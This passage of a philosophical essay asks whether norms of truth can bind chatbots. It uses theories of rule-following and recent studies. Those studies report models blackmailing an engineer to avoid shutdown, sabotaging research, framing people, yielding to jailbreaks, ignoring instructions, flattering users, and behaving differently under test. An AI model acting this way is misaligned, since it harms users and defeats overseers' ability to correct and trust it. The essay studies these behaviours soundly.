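Liapis and Panagopoulos give the hypothetical example of teachers who borrow a model's wording for their feedback, put it into a marking scheme, and then take marks off pupils who write differently. People can also reject a model's wording. The word "delve" became much rarer in scientific preprint abstracts after it gained a reputation as a sign of ChatGPT.

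If the marking scheme did become a norm, its authority would come from the teachers, and the model would have supplied only the wording. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that people who adopt a machine's phrases lend those phrases their own credibility, because listeners no longer see where the phrases came from. If a pupil copies "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" from a chatbot into her essay, the claim becomes hers, and her teacher can ask her to defend it. Ben could refer his friend to Clara, who had vouched for what she told him. The pupil can say where she found the sentence, but she can't refer her teacher to anyone who vouched for it, unless people come to treat the chatbot as answerable.

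## What it would take for a norm to bind a system

People can hold a chatbot to a standard of truth even if that standard does not bind the chatbot itself. To explain what is missing, we need to distinguish four relations a system can have to a norm.

A system is assessable by a norm if its output can meet or violate the norm. A misprinted atlas is assessable by the norm of truth, and so is every chatbot. Keshet calls this assessability thin normativity and contrasts it with the accountability of a person who deliberately deceives someone.

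A system conforms to a norm if its behaviour fits the norm, for whatever reason. A toy that says "Madrid" whenever a child presses its button gives a true answer if she asks for the capital of Spain, but it would say the same if she asked for the capital of France.

A system responds to a norm if the norm helps to produce its behaviour. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a shopper and writes down everything he buys. The shopper has his own list, and the two lists end up identical. But if the lists say butter and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should replace the margarine with butter. A researcher who records how often a chatbot names the right capital is describing its behaviour, as the detective does. To show that the chatbot responds to the norm of truth, she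 would have to find something in it that works like the shopper's list, such as a state that detects a conflict between an answer and the facts and changes the answer.

A norm binds a system if the system treats breaking the norm as a failure to be put right. When an oil warning light comes on, one driver might top up the oil, while another sticks tape over the light. Both respond to the light, but only the first treats the lack of oil as the problem. Similarly, a chatbot might withdraw a false answer only to stop its user complaining. A chatbot bound by the norm of truth would also look for errors that nobody had noticed and warn people who had relied on them.

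Toribio applies a related distinction to mistakes. John Haugeland describes a bird that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. When it rejects a rare harmless one, Haugeland sees no grounds for saying it took the butterfly to be poisonous. Toribio thinks the bird did misrepresent the butterfly, but mindlessly, because it isn't responsible for the mistake. She contrasts it with Joe, a logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet says St. Louis is larger than London. Joe should have done better, and we can ask him for his reasons.

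If training gave a chatbot states with the function of tracking Spain's capital, its answer "Barcelona" could be a mistake like the bird's. If it had already written that the Spanish constitution names Madrid as the capital, the answer would look more like Joe's mistake. But the chatbot would also have to treat the contradiction as something to resolve.

### Giving a damn

Haugeland thought that computers fail at this point. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* reports him as saying that computers "don't give a damn". In a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he explained why this matters. A claim is about the world only if the way the world is could make it wrong. Scientists expose their claims to this risk by holding theories that rule out some results and then running experiments that might produce those results. A person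 who didn't care when theory and experiment conflicted couldn't be a scientist, because the conflict wouldn't prompt her to do anything.

Haugeland's essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) develops the idea through chess. Suppose a player looks up and sees her only bishop on a square of the wrong colour. She insists that a bishop can't have moved there, so she looks again and asks whether somebody knocked the table. If pieces keep turning up on impossible squares whatever she does, she must be ready to say that this isn't chess and give up the game. The rules would not bind her if she simply accepted the first impossible position, but her insistence would no longer be responsive to the board if no run of such positions could make her stop. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* likewise treats resilience as a requirement of genuine rule-following that philosophers often overlook.

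*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland gives unequal rank to the skill of recognising what is on a chessboard and the skill of recognising whether it meets the standards of chess. The paper argues that this leaves him with a nearly conventionalist account of our relation to the world. The objection matters more for how objective our standards are than for whether they bind us, since even a purely conventional rule can bind a player.

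In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher turn Haugeland's idea into three levels of self-criticism. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps his memories in a notebook. The notebook gives the Museum of Modern Art's address as 11 East 53rd Street. He goes there, finds no museum, calls to ask, and changes "East" to "West". Later he notices that the notes he makes when drunk keep misleading him, so he changes his policy for making notes. Finally, he develops a tremor that makes everything he writes illegible, and he gives up the notebook.

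A chatbot with a lasting memory and a search tool could go through similar stages. It could replace "Barcelona" with "Madrid" after checking an atlas, notice that it often gets capitals wrong when it answers from memory, and start looking them up. If looking them up failed too, it could stop answering such questions. Adams and Maher say that new policies of this kind needn't be conscious, so nothing in the first two levels obviously excludes a machine. But they say that all three levels depend on caring about getting things right. An artificial system could care in this way if caring is just a reliable tendency to do all this; otherwise, we need to know what more caring involves.

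The Lancaster course notes connect it with having a self that experiences can enlarge or diminish, as when someone feels ashamed. Haugeland himself emphasised responsibility. He said that people can refuse to follow a given rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He called it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule.

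A processor's inability to refuse to run a chatbot's code is weak evidence that a computer system can't refuse anything. In the same interview, Haugeland gives the systems reply to Searle's Chinese Room, which distinguishes a processor from the whole system. That distinction applies here too. The chatbot can refuse a user's request, just as a person can refuse an order although none of her neurons can refuse to fire. Haugeland may still be right that a chatbot's refusals express no responsibility, but he doesn't show this by pointing to the processor.

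Brian Cantwell Smith, who built on Haugeland's work, distinguished reckoning from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is skill at calculation and finding patterns, and Smith thought AI at the time could do nothing else. Judgment is deliberation by someone who is committed to the world itself, and who therefore corrects her picture of it when the two conflict. An automatic bank system that rejects a dead man's death certificate because its records list him as alive is reckoning, even if it handles records well. A clerk who realizes that the records must be wrong is using judgment.

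On Haugeland's and Smith's accounts, the chatbot would have to withdraw "Barcelona" because Madrid is the capital, not because the withdrawal pleases someone. Haugeland goes further and makes this sort of responsibility a condition for the kind of original intentionality he thinks only people have. On his view, a chatbot couldn't have false beliefs like ours unless it cared whether they were true. Toribio's bird example suggests that simpler misrepresentation doesn't require caring about truth.

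### Whether anyone can bind herself

Caring about the truth explains why someone corrects a mistake, but not why she must. Crowell's *Commitment* discusses Christine Korsgaard's answer that agents bind themselves. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard calls a practical identity "a description under which you value yourself", such as being a father or a teacher. A teacher who values herself as a teacher has a reason to correct what she told her class about Spain, because leaving it uncorrected would make her a worse teacher. Someone who merely holds the job may know what people expect of teachers without being moved by it. A chatbot would need a comparable conception of itself, such as being an honest adviser, and would have to withdraw "Barcelona" because it could not leave the mistake uncorrected and still be an honest adviser.

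But someone who can impose a norm on herself can apparently also lift it. If the teacher decides she no longer cares about teaching well, she seems to have repealed the rule rather than broken it. Joseph Rouse, using an image from Kierkegaard, compares such authority to that of a monarch in a country where revolution is legitimate.

Kant answers that a free agent doesn't choose the basic law. Reason supplies it, and acting against it puts her in conflict with her own rational will. Crowell asks why she is obliged to care about that conflict. Korsgaard tries to explain why. She grants that you can stop caring about being a father or a teacher, but you will still need reasons to do anything at all. To have any reasons, she argues, you must value yourself as a creature that needs them, so this identity isn't optional. Crowell replies that this "must" only describes what having reasons involves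 and doesn't create an obligation.

Stephen Darwall bases the binding force of norms on the claims people make on one another. On a view like his, if I promise you something, I can't cancel the promise by changing my mind, because only you can release me. Crowell objects that I still have to take your claim as a reason, and nobody else can do that for me. His own answer, drawn from Heidegger, is that we can abandon any particular identity but still face the question of what to be, so we can't avoid treating some things as reasons and being responsible for doing so. We can't revoke this responsibility because we never imposed it on ourselves.

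Crowell's answer explains why a person can't escape reasons altogether, but not why she can't escape a particular norm, such as checking her facts before a lesson. It also starts from what it is like to be human, and doesn't establish whether what to be is an open question for a chatbot.

The puzzle may also rest on too strict a standard for binding. A chess player who quits the club today hasn't made yesterday's illegal move legal. She also couldn't have made it legal during the game by deciding that it was, since that would have been cheating. Haugeland's player gives up chess only when what happens on the board makes her efforts to keep playing fail, which is different from dropping a rule whenever it gets in the way. A norm can bind someone who is free to leave, as long as leaving differs from complying and she treats it as different.

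For chatbots, the more pressing worry is that other people can remove the norm. Supplying a false answer for a teacher's quiz is harmless, because an honest person might do the same. But if a user writes, "From now on, Barcelona is the capital of Spain," and the chatbot then tells everyone so, including a traveller looking for an embassy, its earlier commitment to the truth was no firmer than a setting that a user could change. A chatbot that conceived of itself as an honest adviser would supply the false quiz answer but refuse to mislead the traveller.

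### A score and the system it produces

Sarma wants a test that depends on how a system is built, not on what it feels. She requires the system to treat some boundaries as ones it may not trade for anything else, and to be able to halt when one of them is threatened, even if continuing has the highest expected value. If the chatbot had no evidence for "Barcelona", it would have to stop before saying it, and the reason would have to be that asserting things without evidence is impermissible, not that silence would get a better score.

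Sarma argues that no system trained by optimisation can meet either requirement. Training optimises a single number, so developers have to put accuracy, politeness and everything else they value on one scale. In her example, accuracy adds 100 to the score, so the system will give up accuracy to gain 101 units of user satisfaction.

The example works only if user satisfaction can reach 101. Suppose instead that an answer's score is

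100T + U,

where T is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, and U measures user satisfaction from 0 to 10. A true answer then scores at least 100 and a false one at most 10, so no amount of satisfaction can make up for a known falsehood. Such a score would still reward some risks. An answer that delights the user but has a probability p of being false has an expected score of 100(1 − p) + 10, which beats a certain but unwelcome truth whenever p is below 0.1. But a doctor who would never sell a patient's life may prescribe a drug with a rare fatal side effect, so accepting risks doesn't show that she lacks firm principles.

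Real preference training is much messier than this formula. Sarma cites chatbots that agree with their users' false statements, and others that stopped refusing harmful requests when users prompted them cleverly. These are good reasons to doubt that those chatbots had firm boundaries, but they don't show that no trained system could have any.

Her argument also moves too quickly from the training score to the trained model. She says that a refusal learned in training is by definition a weighted part of the reward function. But the reward function helped determine the model's parameters, and an ordinary chatbot doesn't calculate a reward when it answers. Suppose an optimiser tries a million short programs and keeps the one with the highest total score, which contains the line "if no source supports the answer, stop". When that program stops, it hasn't compared the value of stopping with the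 value of continuing. The network that learned to add modulo 113 was also trained on a single score, but it learned to add angles.

A better argument for Sarma's conclusion would start from the model's output. The standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, so the model never completely rules out a forbidden answer. However, developers often set the sampling program to discard unlikely tokens, and the model can produce a token that ends its answer. Chance also affects human self-control.

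Sarma considers the objection that human brains are also products of optimisation, since evolution selected them for reproductive success. She replies that the resulting mechanisms follow their own logic and don't calculate fitness from moment to moment, so the prefrontal cortex can override a desire for reward. This is a good defence of people, but it works just as well for language models. If selection by one measure can build a mechanism that overrides reward, training on one score might do the same, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

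Even brains may not pass Sarma's test. She says that if a system's boundary gives way under enough pressure, it was only ever a strong preference. Most people would abandon most of their principles if pressed hard enough. Sarma answers that a person who fails to stop still has the capacity to stop. But she also holds that outside observers can establish only the absence of this capacity, so they could never confirm that a person, or any other system, passes her test.

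A further problem with her account of halting is that avoiding reasoning isn't enough to make an alarm reliable, since a reflex can misfire too. She argues that the alarm can't depend on reasoning, because that reasoning might be faulty and need another monitor, and so on without end. She concludes that the alarm must interrupt directly, as pain makes a hand pull back from a stove, or as a watchdog timer restarts a computer that has hung.

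Halting is also easy to build. Sarma contrasts a pilot, who stops relying on contradictory instruments, with an autopilot that carries on. But in 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected itself after ice blocked the speed sensors and their readings disagreed, and nobody would say it recognised a duty. Sarma requires the alarm to detect a breach of a norm, not just a fault, but she doesn't explain what in a machine or a brain would distinguish the two.

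### Keeping to a goal as conditions change

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a test for whether a system has a meta-reflective capacity. An experimenter chooses a goal and an environment, and identifies the constraints that limit the system's performance, such as its memory, its energy or a misleading message in its input. The system is resource-rational if its strategy achieves the goal at least as well as any other strategy available under those constraints. It has a meta-reflective capacity if it stays resource-rational when the experimenter changes the constraints.

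Suppose a chatbot has to name the capitals of 100 countries. It answers from memory and gets 90 right, which is the best it can do. The experimenter then gives it an atlas. If it keeps answering from memory, it will still get 90 right, but it fails the test because it could have done better. If it looks everything up, it will get 100. Next, the experimenter allows it only enough time to look up 50 countries. Now it should look up the ones it is least sure of, and if those include all ten of its errors, it will still get 100.

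Fleig-Goldstein holds that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to the goal. The commitment's strength depends on which changes defeat it. A vegan who would eat meat only when starving is more committed than one who would also eat it to be polite. If one would eat meat only when starving and the other only to be polite, neither would count as more committed.

The test can also distinguish people who behave alike. Two vegans on a desert island both eat meat to survive, but one thinks this is wrong and the other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. If their willpower became stronger, only the first might stop eating meat.

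When a user told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that 3 + 3 is 7, it might agree and apologise, but its successor GPT-4 stuck to 6. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that some language models have a genuine but limited commitment to norms of reasoning. He contrasts these models with image generators that users asked to draw a room with no elephant. Some drew an elephant, apologised when users objected, and then drew another. In judging whether these systems were committed to a norm, he sensibly gives more weight to the repeated mistake than to the apology.

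Fleig-Goldstein's test improves considerably on asking a chatbot what it values, but it seems to measure flexible competence more than commitment. A satnav that finds a new route when a road closes, and dims its screen when the battery runs low, is flexibly pursuing the driver's destination. He accepts consequences of this kind, saying that a toaster that could fetch bread, or order more online when it ran out, would be weakly committed to making toast.

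One could object that the satnav drops its goal as soon as the driver enters another. Fleig-Goldstein could treat the new instruction as one more change for the experimenter to try, and say that the satnav fails to withstand it. But then the satnav would pass if its makers locked the destination, and that wouldn't make missing the destination a failure for the satnav.

People can also be committed without being flexible. A father devoted to getting his daughter to school on time may freeze when her bus doesn't come. He fails to find the best remaining way to get her there, but his distress and his apology to her teacher suggest that he lacked competence, not commitment. Fleig-Goldstein could call his panic a constraint and ask what he would do without it. That may be the right question, but then judging his commitment requires evidence beyond how well he adapts.

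By this test, the chatbot that said "Barcelona" would have to change its answer when it saw a reliable atlas, and then keep to "Madrid" when a confident user insisted that its first answer was right. If it lost access to the atlas, it would have to use the best means it had left. Its reason for doing all this wouldn't matter. Fleig-Goldstein says that a machine that recycles only to win people's trust, so that it can deceive them later, is still committed to recycling as a means to its larger aim. A chatbot that corrected "Barcelona" only to win trust would be committed to accuracy in the same way. Haugeland and Korsgaard would deny that the norm of truth bound this chatbot, since it would have no reason to correct an error once leaving the error served its aim better.

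## Whether norms instilled by training can be the system's own

Suppose developers train a chatbot until it reliably withdraws the claim that Spain's capital is "Barcelona" when shown an atlas, and keeps to "Madrid" when a user insists otherwise. A sceptic can say that the standard still belongs to the developers, because they chose it and adjusted the model until its behaviour fitted.

Eurasia Review's *AI's Moral Compass* raises a political version of this objection to the constitution in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The article criticizes the document for reflecting its makers' liberal assumptions, and recommends the Catechism of the Catholic Church instead. But if values from outside can never be a model's own, the Catechism's values couldn't be Claude's own either, even if they were better.

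### Norms from upbringing

People also get their norms from others. Parents praise a child for telling the truth and scold her for lying long before she can judge whether honesty is a good idea. Some parents have raised their children to steal. If norms taught by others could never become a person's own, hardly anyone would have their own norms.

The sceptic might answer that a child learns from many adults who disagree with one another, while a single company decides what to reward in a model. But the company starts with a model already trained on human text. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that this pre-training produces a model that understands human values fairly well. He may be right, but understanding a value is different from holding it, since even a swindler has to understand honesty well enough to know what his victims expect.

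Children can also come to reject what they were taught. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) draws on moral psychology to describe how. People respond to moral situations quickly and intuitively, but by reflecting more slowly they can notice a conflict, override the quick response and gradually change it. For example, a woman whose parents taught her never to contradict her elders may catch her uncle lying to the family and decide that honesty matters more. Although she didn't invent her norms, we call them her own partly because she can revise them in this way.

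Upbringing also produces mere habits. British children learn to look right before crossing a road, because cars there drive on the left. A visitor from London who looks right and steps out in Madrid is following the habit where it no longer serves its purpose. Another visitor, who learned from the same drill to make sure that nothing is coming, looks left. Anyone who defends trained norms by comparing training with upbringing has to show that training can give a model a norm it has made its own, like making sure the road is clear, and not just a drilled habit, like looking right.

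The example suggests three signs that someone has taken over a norm and not just formed a habit. First, she should follow it in cases unlike those in training, because a norm applies to whatever falls under it, while a habit depends on familiar cues. Second, she should follow it under pressure, such as when friends halfway across the road shout at her to hurry, because the norm gives her a reason to resist, while a habit gives way to a cue with a stronger pull. Third, when a habit fails to operate, nothing more follows, but someone who has taken over the norm and realises that she didn't look will treat this as a mistake, even if no car came and nobody saw.

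Each sign can mislead on its own. Some habits are very broad, stubborn people resist good arguments as well as bad ones, and a spelling checker flags errors without commitment to spelling.

### Advice that changed the adviser

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training carries over to cases unlike the training examples. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional scenarios in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut the agent down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

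They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined a very similar temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to be honest and open, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still declined in these examples but reasoned more about its ethics and values. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce the other kinds of misbehaviour that separate audits looked for, so the model seemed to have learned something like how to appear well behaved.

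In another set of training examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated work, and the chatbot only gives advice. Three million tokens of these examples improved behaviour in the tests as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did best overall on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

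Advising other people changed what the model did when it faced temptation itself. This is good evidence that training can do more than teach set responses to familiar prompts, but weaker evidence that the model was applying to itself a principle it had endorsed for others. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original model treated each test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

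Perhaps training changed what the model expected an AI character to do, just as a novelist can learn to write honest characters without becoming more honest. The comparison is limited, because when a model works as an agent, its character's actions, such as sending emails, have real effects.

Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. This would be odd if the model had made the norm its own, since a teacher who values honesty won't start lying because she is wearing a colleague's name badge. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. The norms may belong to a role that the model plays more fully at some times than at others.

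Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because the advice dataset was the best of many that Kutasov and colleagues tried.

A model can even fail to apply a rule consistently to the same case. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether chatbot answers broke rules. One answer encouraged a user to give a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks, without suggesting that they consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw the rule alone, but found no violation when the rule appeared within OpenAI's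 Model Spec, a long document on how models should behave. Such inconsistencies became more common as the number of rules grew, and almost always made the models more lenient. People also overlook clauses in long contracts, so the cause may be limited attention rather than a lack of commitment, but a norm still can't guide a model that doesn't notice when the norm applies.

### Giving way under pressure

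Millière argues that preference training gives models only shallow tendencies to respond in approved ways to particular kinds of request. When being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, a model follows whichever tendency the prompt's wording triggers more strongly. He cites research showing that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of answers to sensitive requests, and that a little further training, even on harmless examples, can undo its effects.

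Models that reason before answering had the same problem. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes wrote that a request might be unsafe and then complied anyway. In a test that used the most effective techniques, 28 percent of the attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded. Millière saw more promise in a newer method that trains models to reason about written safety policies, but he didn't think it had solved the problem.

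He accepts that con artists exploit similar conflicts in people, especially when they are tired or in a hurry. An employee who gives a password to a caller posing as a desperate colleague usually still cares about security but has misjudged what it requires. Some of the models' failures may be misjudgments too, and misapplying a norm is different from not having one. This explanation is less plausible for R1, which had already written down the reason to refuse.

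Pressure can also come from the task itself. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* describes tests in which the security firm Irregular told the model GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, which let it reach correct answers.

In other cases, training itself makes a system susceptible to pressure, because raters also reward flattery. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and urge them to act impulsively. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that the problem became apparent only when users reported it after the release. If an annoyed user insisted that the capital of Spain was Barcelona, such a chatbot would already tend to agree.

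Standing firm isn't always right, though, so a good experiment has to compare justified doubts with unjustified ones. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, made this comparison with four fairly small models, which solved mathematical problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Theron chose problems that a model solved on some tries but not others, so its mistakes didn't simply show that the problem was too hard for it.

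At certain steps, Theron replaced the models' stated confidence with 10 percent and let them continue. When the step was mistaken, the models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the figure was 95 percent. But when the step was correct, the low figure led them to abandon sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points.

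The models therefore responded to doubt whether or not it was justified, as would be expected if they had a habit of yielding to it. A person who found "probably wrong" in her own handwriting beside a correct sum would also check the sum, but would normally leave it unchanged. The comparison is a little unfair, because these problems were near the limit of the models' abilities, and people also introduce errors when they redo difficult sums.

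### Catching one's own mistakes

Theron's models rarely expressed doubt when they should have. At the step where they first went wrong, their average confidence that the solution was on track ranged from 95.1 to 99.9 percent. Llama's confidence fell by at least ten points at 8.7 percent of its first errors, but it also fell that much at 4.1 percent of comparable correct steps. The other three models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6 percent of their errors.

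A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own answer contained that claim, it stopped there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

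blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in model's answer) / P(correct | error in user's message),

where each P is the chance that the model ends up with the right answer. A model that recovered from 80 percent of errors in users' messages but only 28 percent of those in its own answers would have a blind spot of 65 percent. The average for 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length was 64.5 percent. A model like this might correct a user who wrote "Barcelona" but let its own "Barcelona" stand.

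People also spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own, but Tsui had inserted most of these errors, so they weren't really the models' own. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The 64.5 percent figure therefore shows that models can fail to use what they know, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

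Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76 percent. That model improved on mathematical problems even though more than 98 percent of the examples came from outside mathematics. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. So training can instil in a model a tendency to correct its own errors, and the tendency can carry over from one subject to another.

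But a model could learn to write "Wait" every so often and benefit from rechecking its work without having detected an error. When Tsui gave several reasoning models an unfinished answer containing an error, they most often began with a word like this. To show that they were responding to the error, we would also need to know how often they began this way after a correct answer.

Tsui then found a direction in the vectors of two small models that distinguished a user's text from the model's own. Shifting the vectors towards "user's text" made the models correct more of the errors in their own answers. So the models corrected a claim more readily when it seemed to be someone else's. Responsibility requires the reverse, since Clara owed Ben's friend a correction because the false claim was hers.

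Written corrections may also leave out some of what happens inside a model. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes inserting errors into the reasoning of R1 models on school mathematics problems. The models reached the right answer with the error still in their reasoning in 55 to 78 percent of cases, and they explicitly corrected it less than 6 percent of the time. The paper concludes that the models correct errors internally without writing out the correction.

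If that is right, Theron's models may also have registered errors that their stated confidence didn't reveal. But a model that corrects its answer and leaves the false step in its written reasoning has done only part of what the norm of truth requires, because the reasoning can still mislead readers.

### Which results would show that a norm is binding

In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a model sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its behaviour in training would shape future models. A system that held a norm might reason this way to protect it, just as an honest person would refuse a pill that would turn her into a liar. But the model might also have been imitating the many characters in its pre-training texts who fear that someone will change them. To test whether the reasoning was more than text about holding a norm, researchers could alter it and see whether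 the model acted differently.

The absence of such reasoning is also weak evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a norm might guide a model without appearing in anything it writes.

Behaviour in tests can overstate or understate a model's commitment to a norm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Their lower compliance in tests isn't necessarily a sign of weak commitment, since people may also respond less urgently to a fire alarm when they know it is a drill. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

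Training can directly reward a system for apologising to users who complain, stating principles eloquently and behaving well in familiar tests. These behaviours therefore fit a drilled disposition as well as they fit a binding norm. Better evidence would come from behaviour that training never rewarded.

Suppose developers train a chatbot to be accurate only about medicines, then use it as a travel assistant. It tells a user that her embassy will be in Barcelona because that is the capital of Spain. Later, while looking up trains for her, it finds a page naming Madrid as the capital. Nobody has asked about the earlier answer, and the chatbot's instructions reward it for finishing quickly. If it stopped to warn her, it would be applying the norm of accuracy to a new subject, keeping to it despite the incentive to finish quickly, and treating its own breach as something to correct.

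Researchers would also have to check that the chatbot was responding to the truth. In another run, it could correctly answer "Madrid" and later find an anonymous note saying that this was wrong. It should check the claim and then keep its answer. Researchers could also look for an internal state that registered the conflict between the answer and the page, remove that state, and see whether the chatbot still sent the warning.

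If the chatbot succeeded in all of this, it would still be showing a disposition, but a disposition to do what accuracy requires in cases it wasn't trained on. Fleig-Goldstein would consider that good evidence of commitment to accuracy, though Haugeland would still ask whether the chatbot cared. The experiment would provide much weaker evidence if developers had already rewarded the chatbot for confessing old mistakes about capitals, since that habit would explain the warning equally well.
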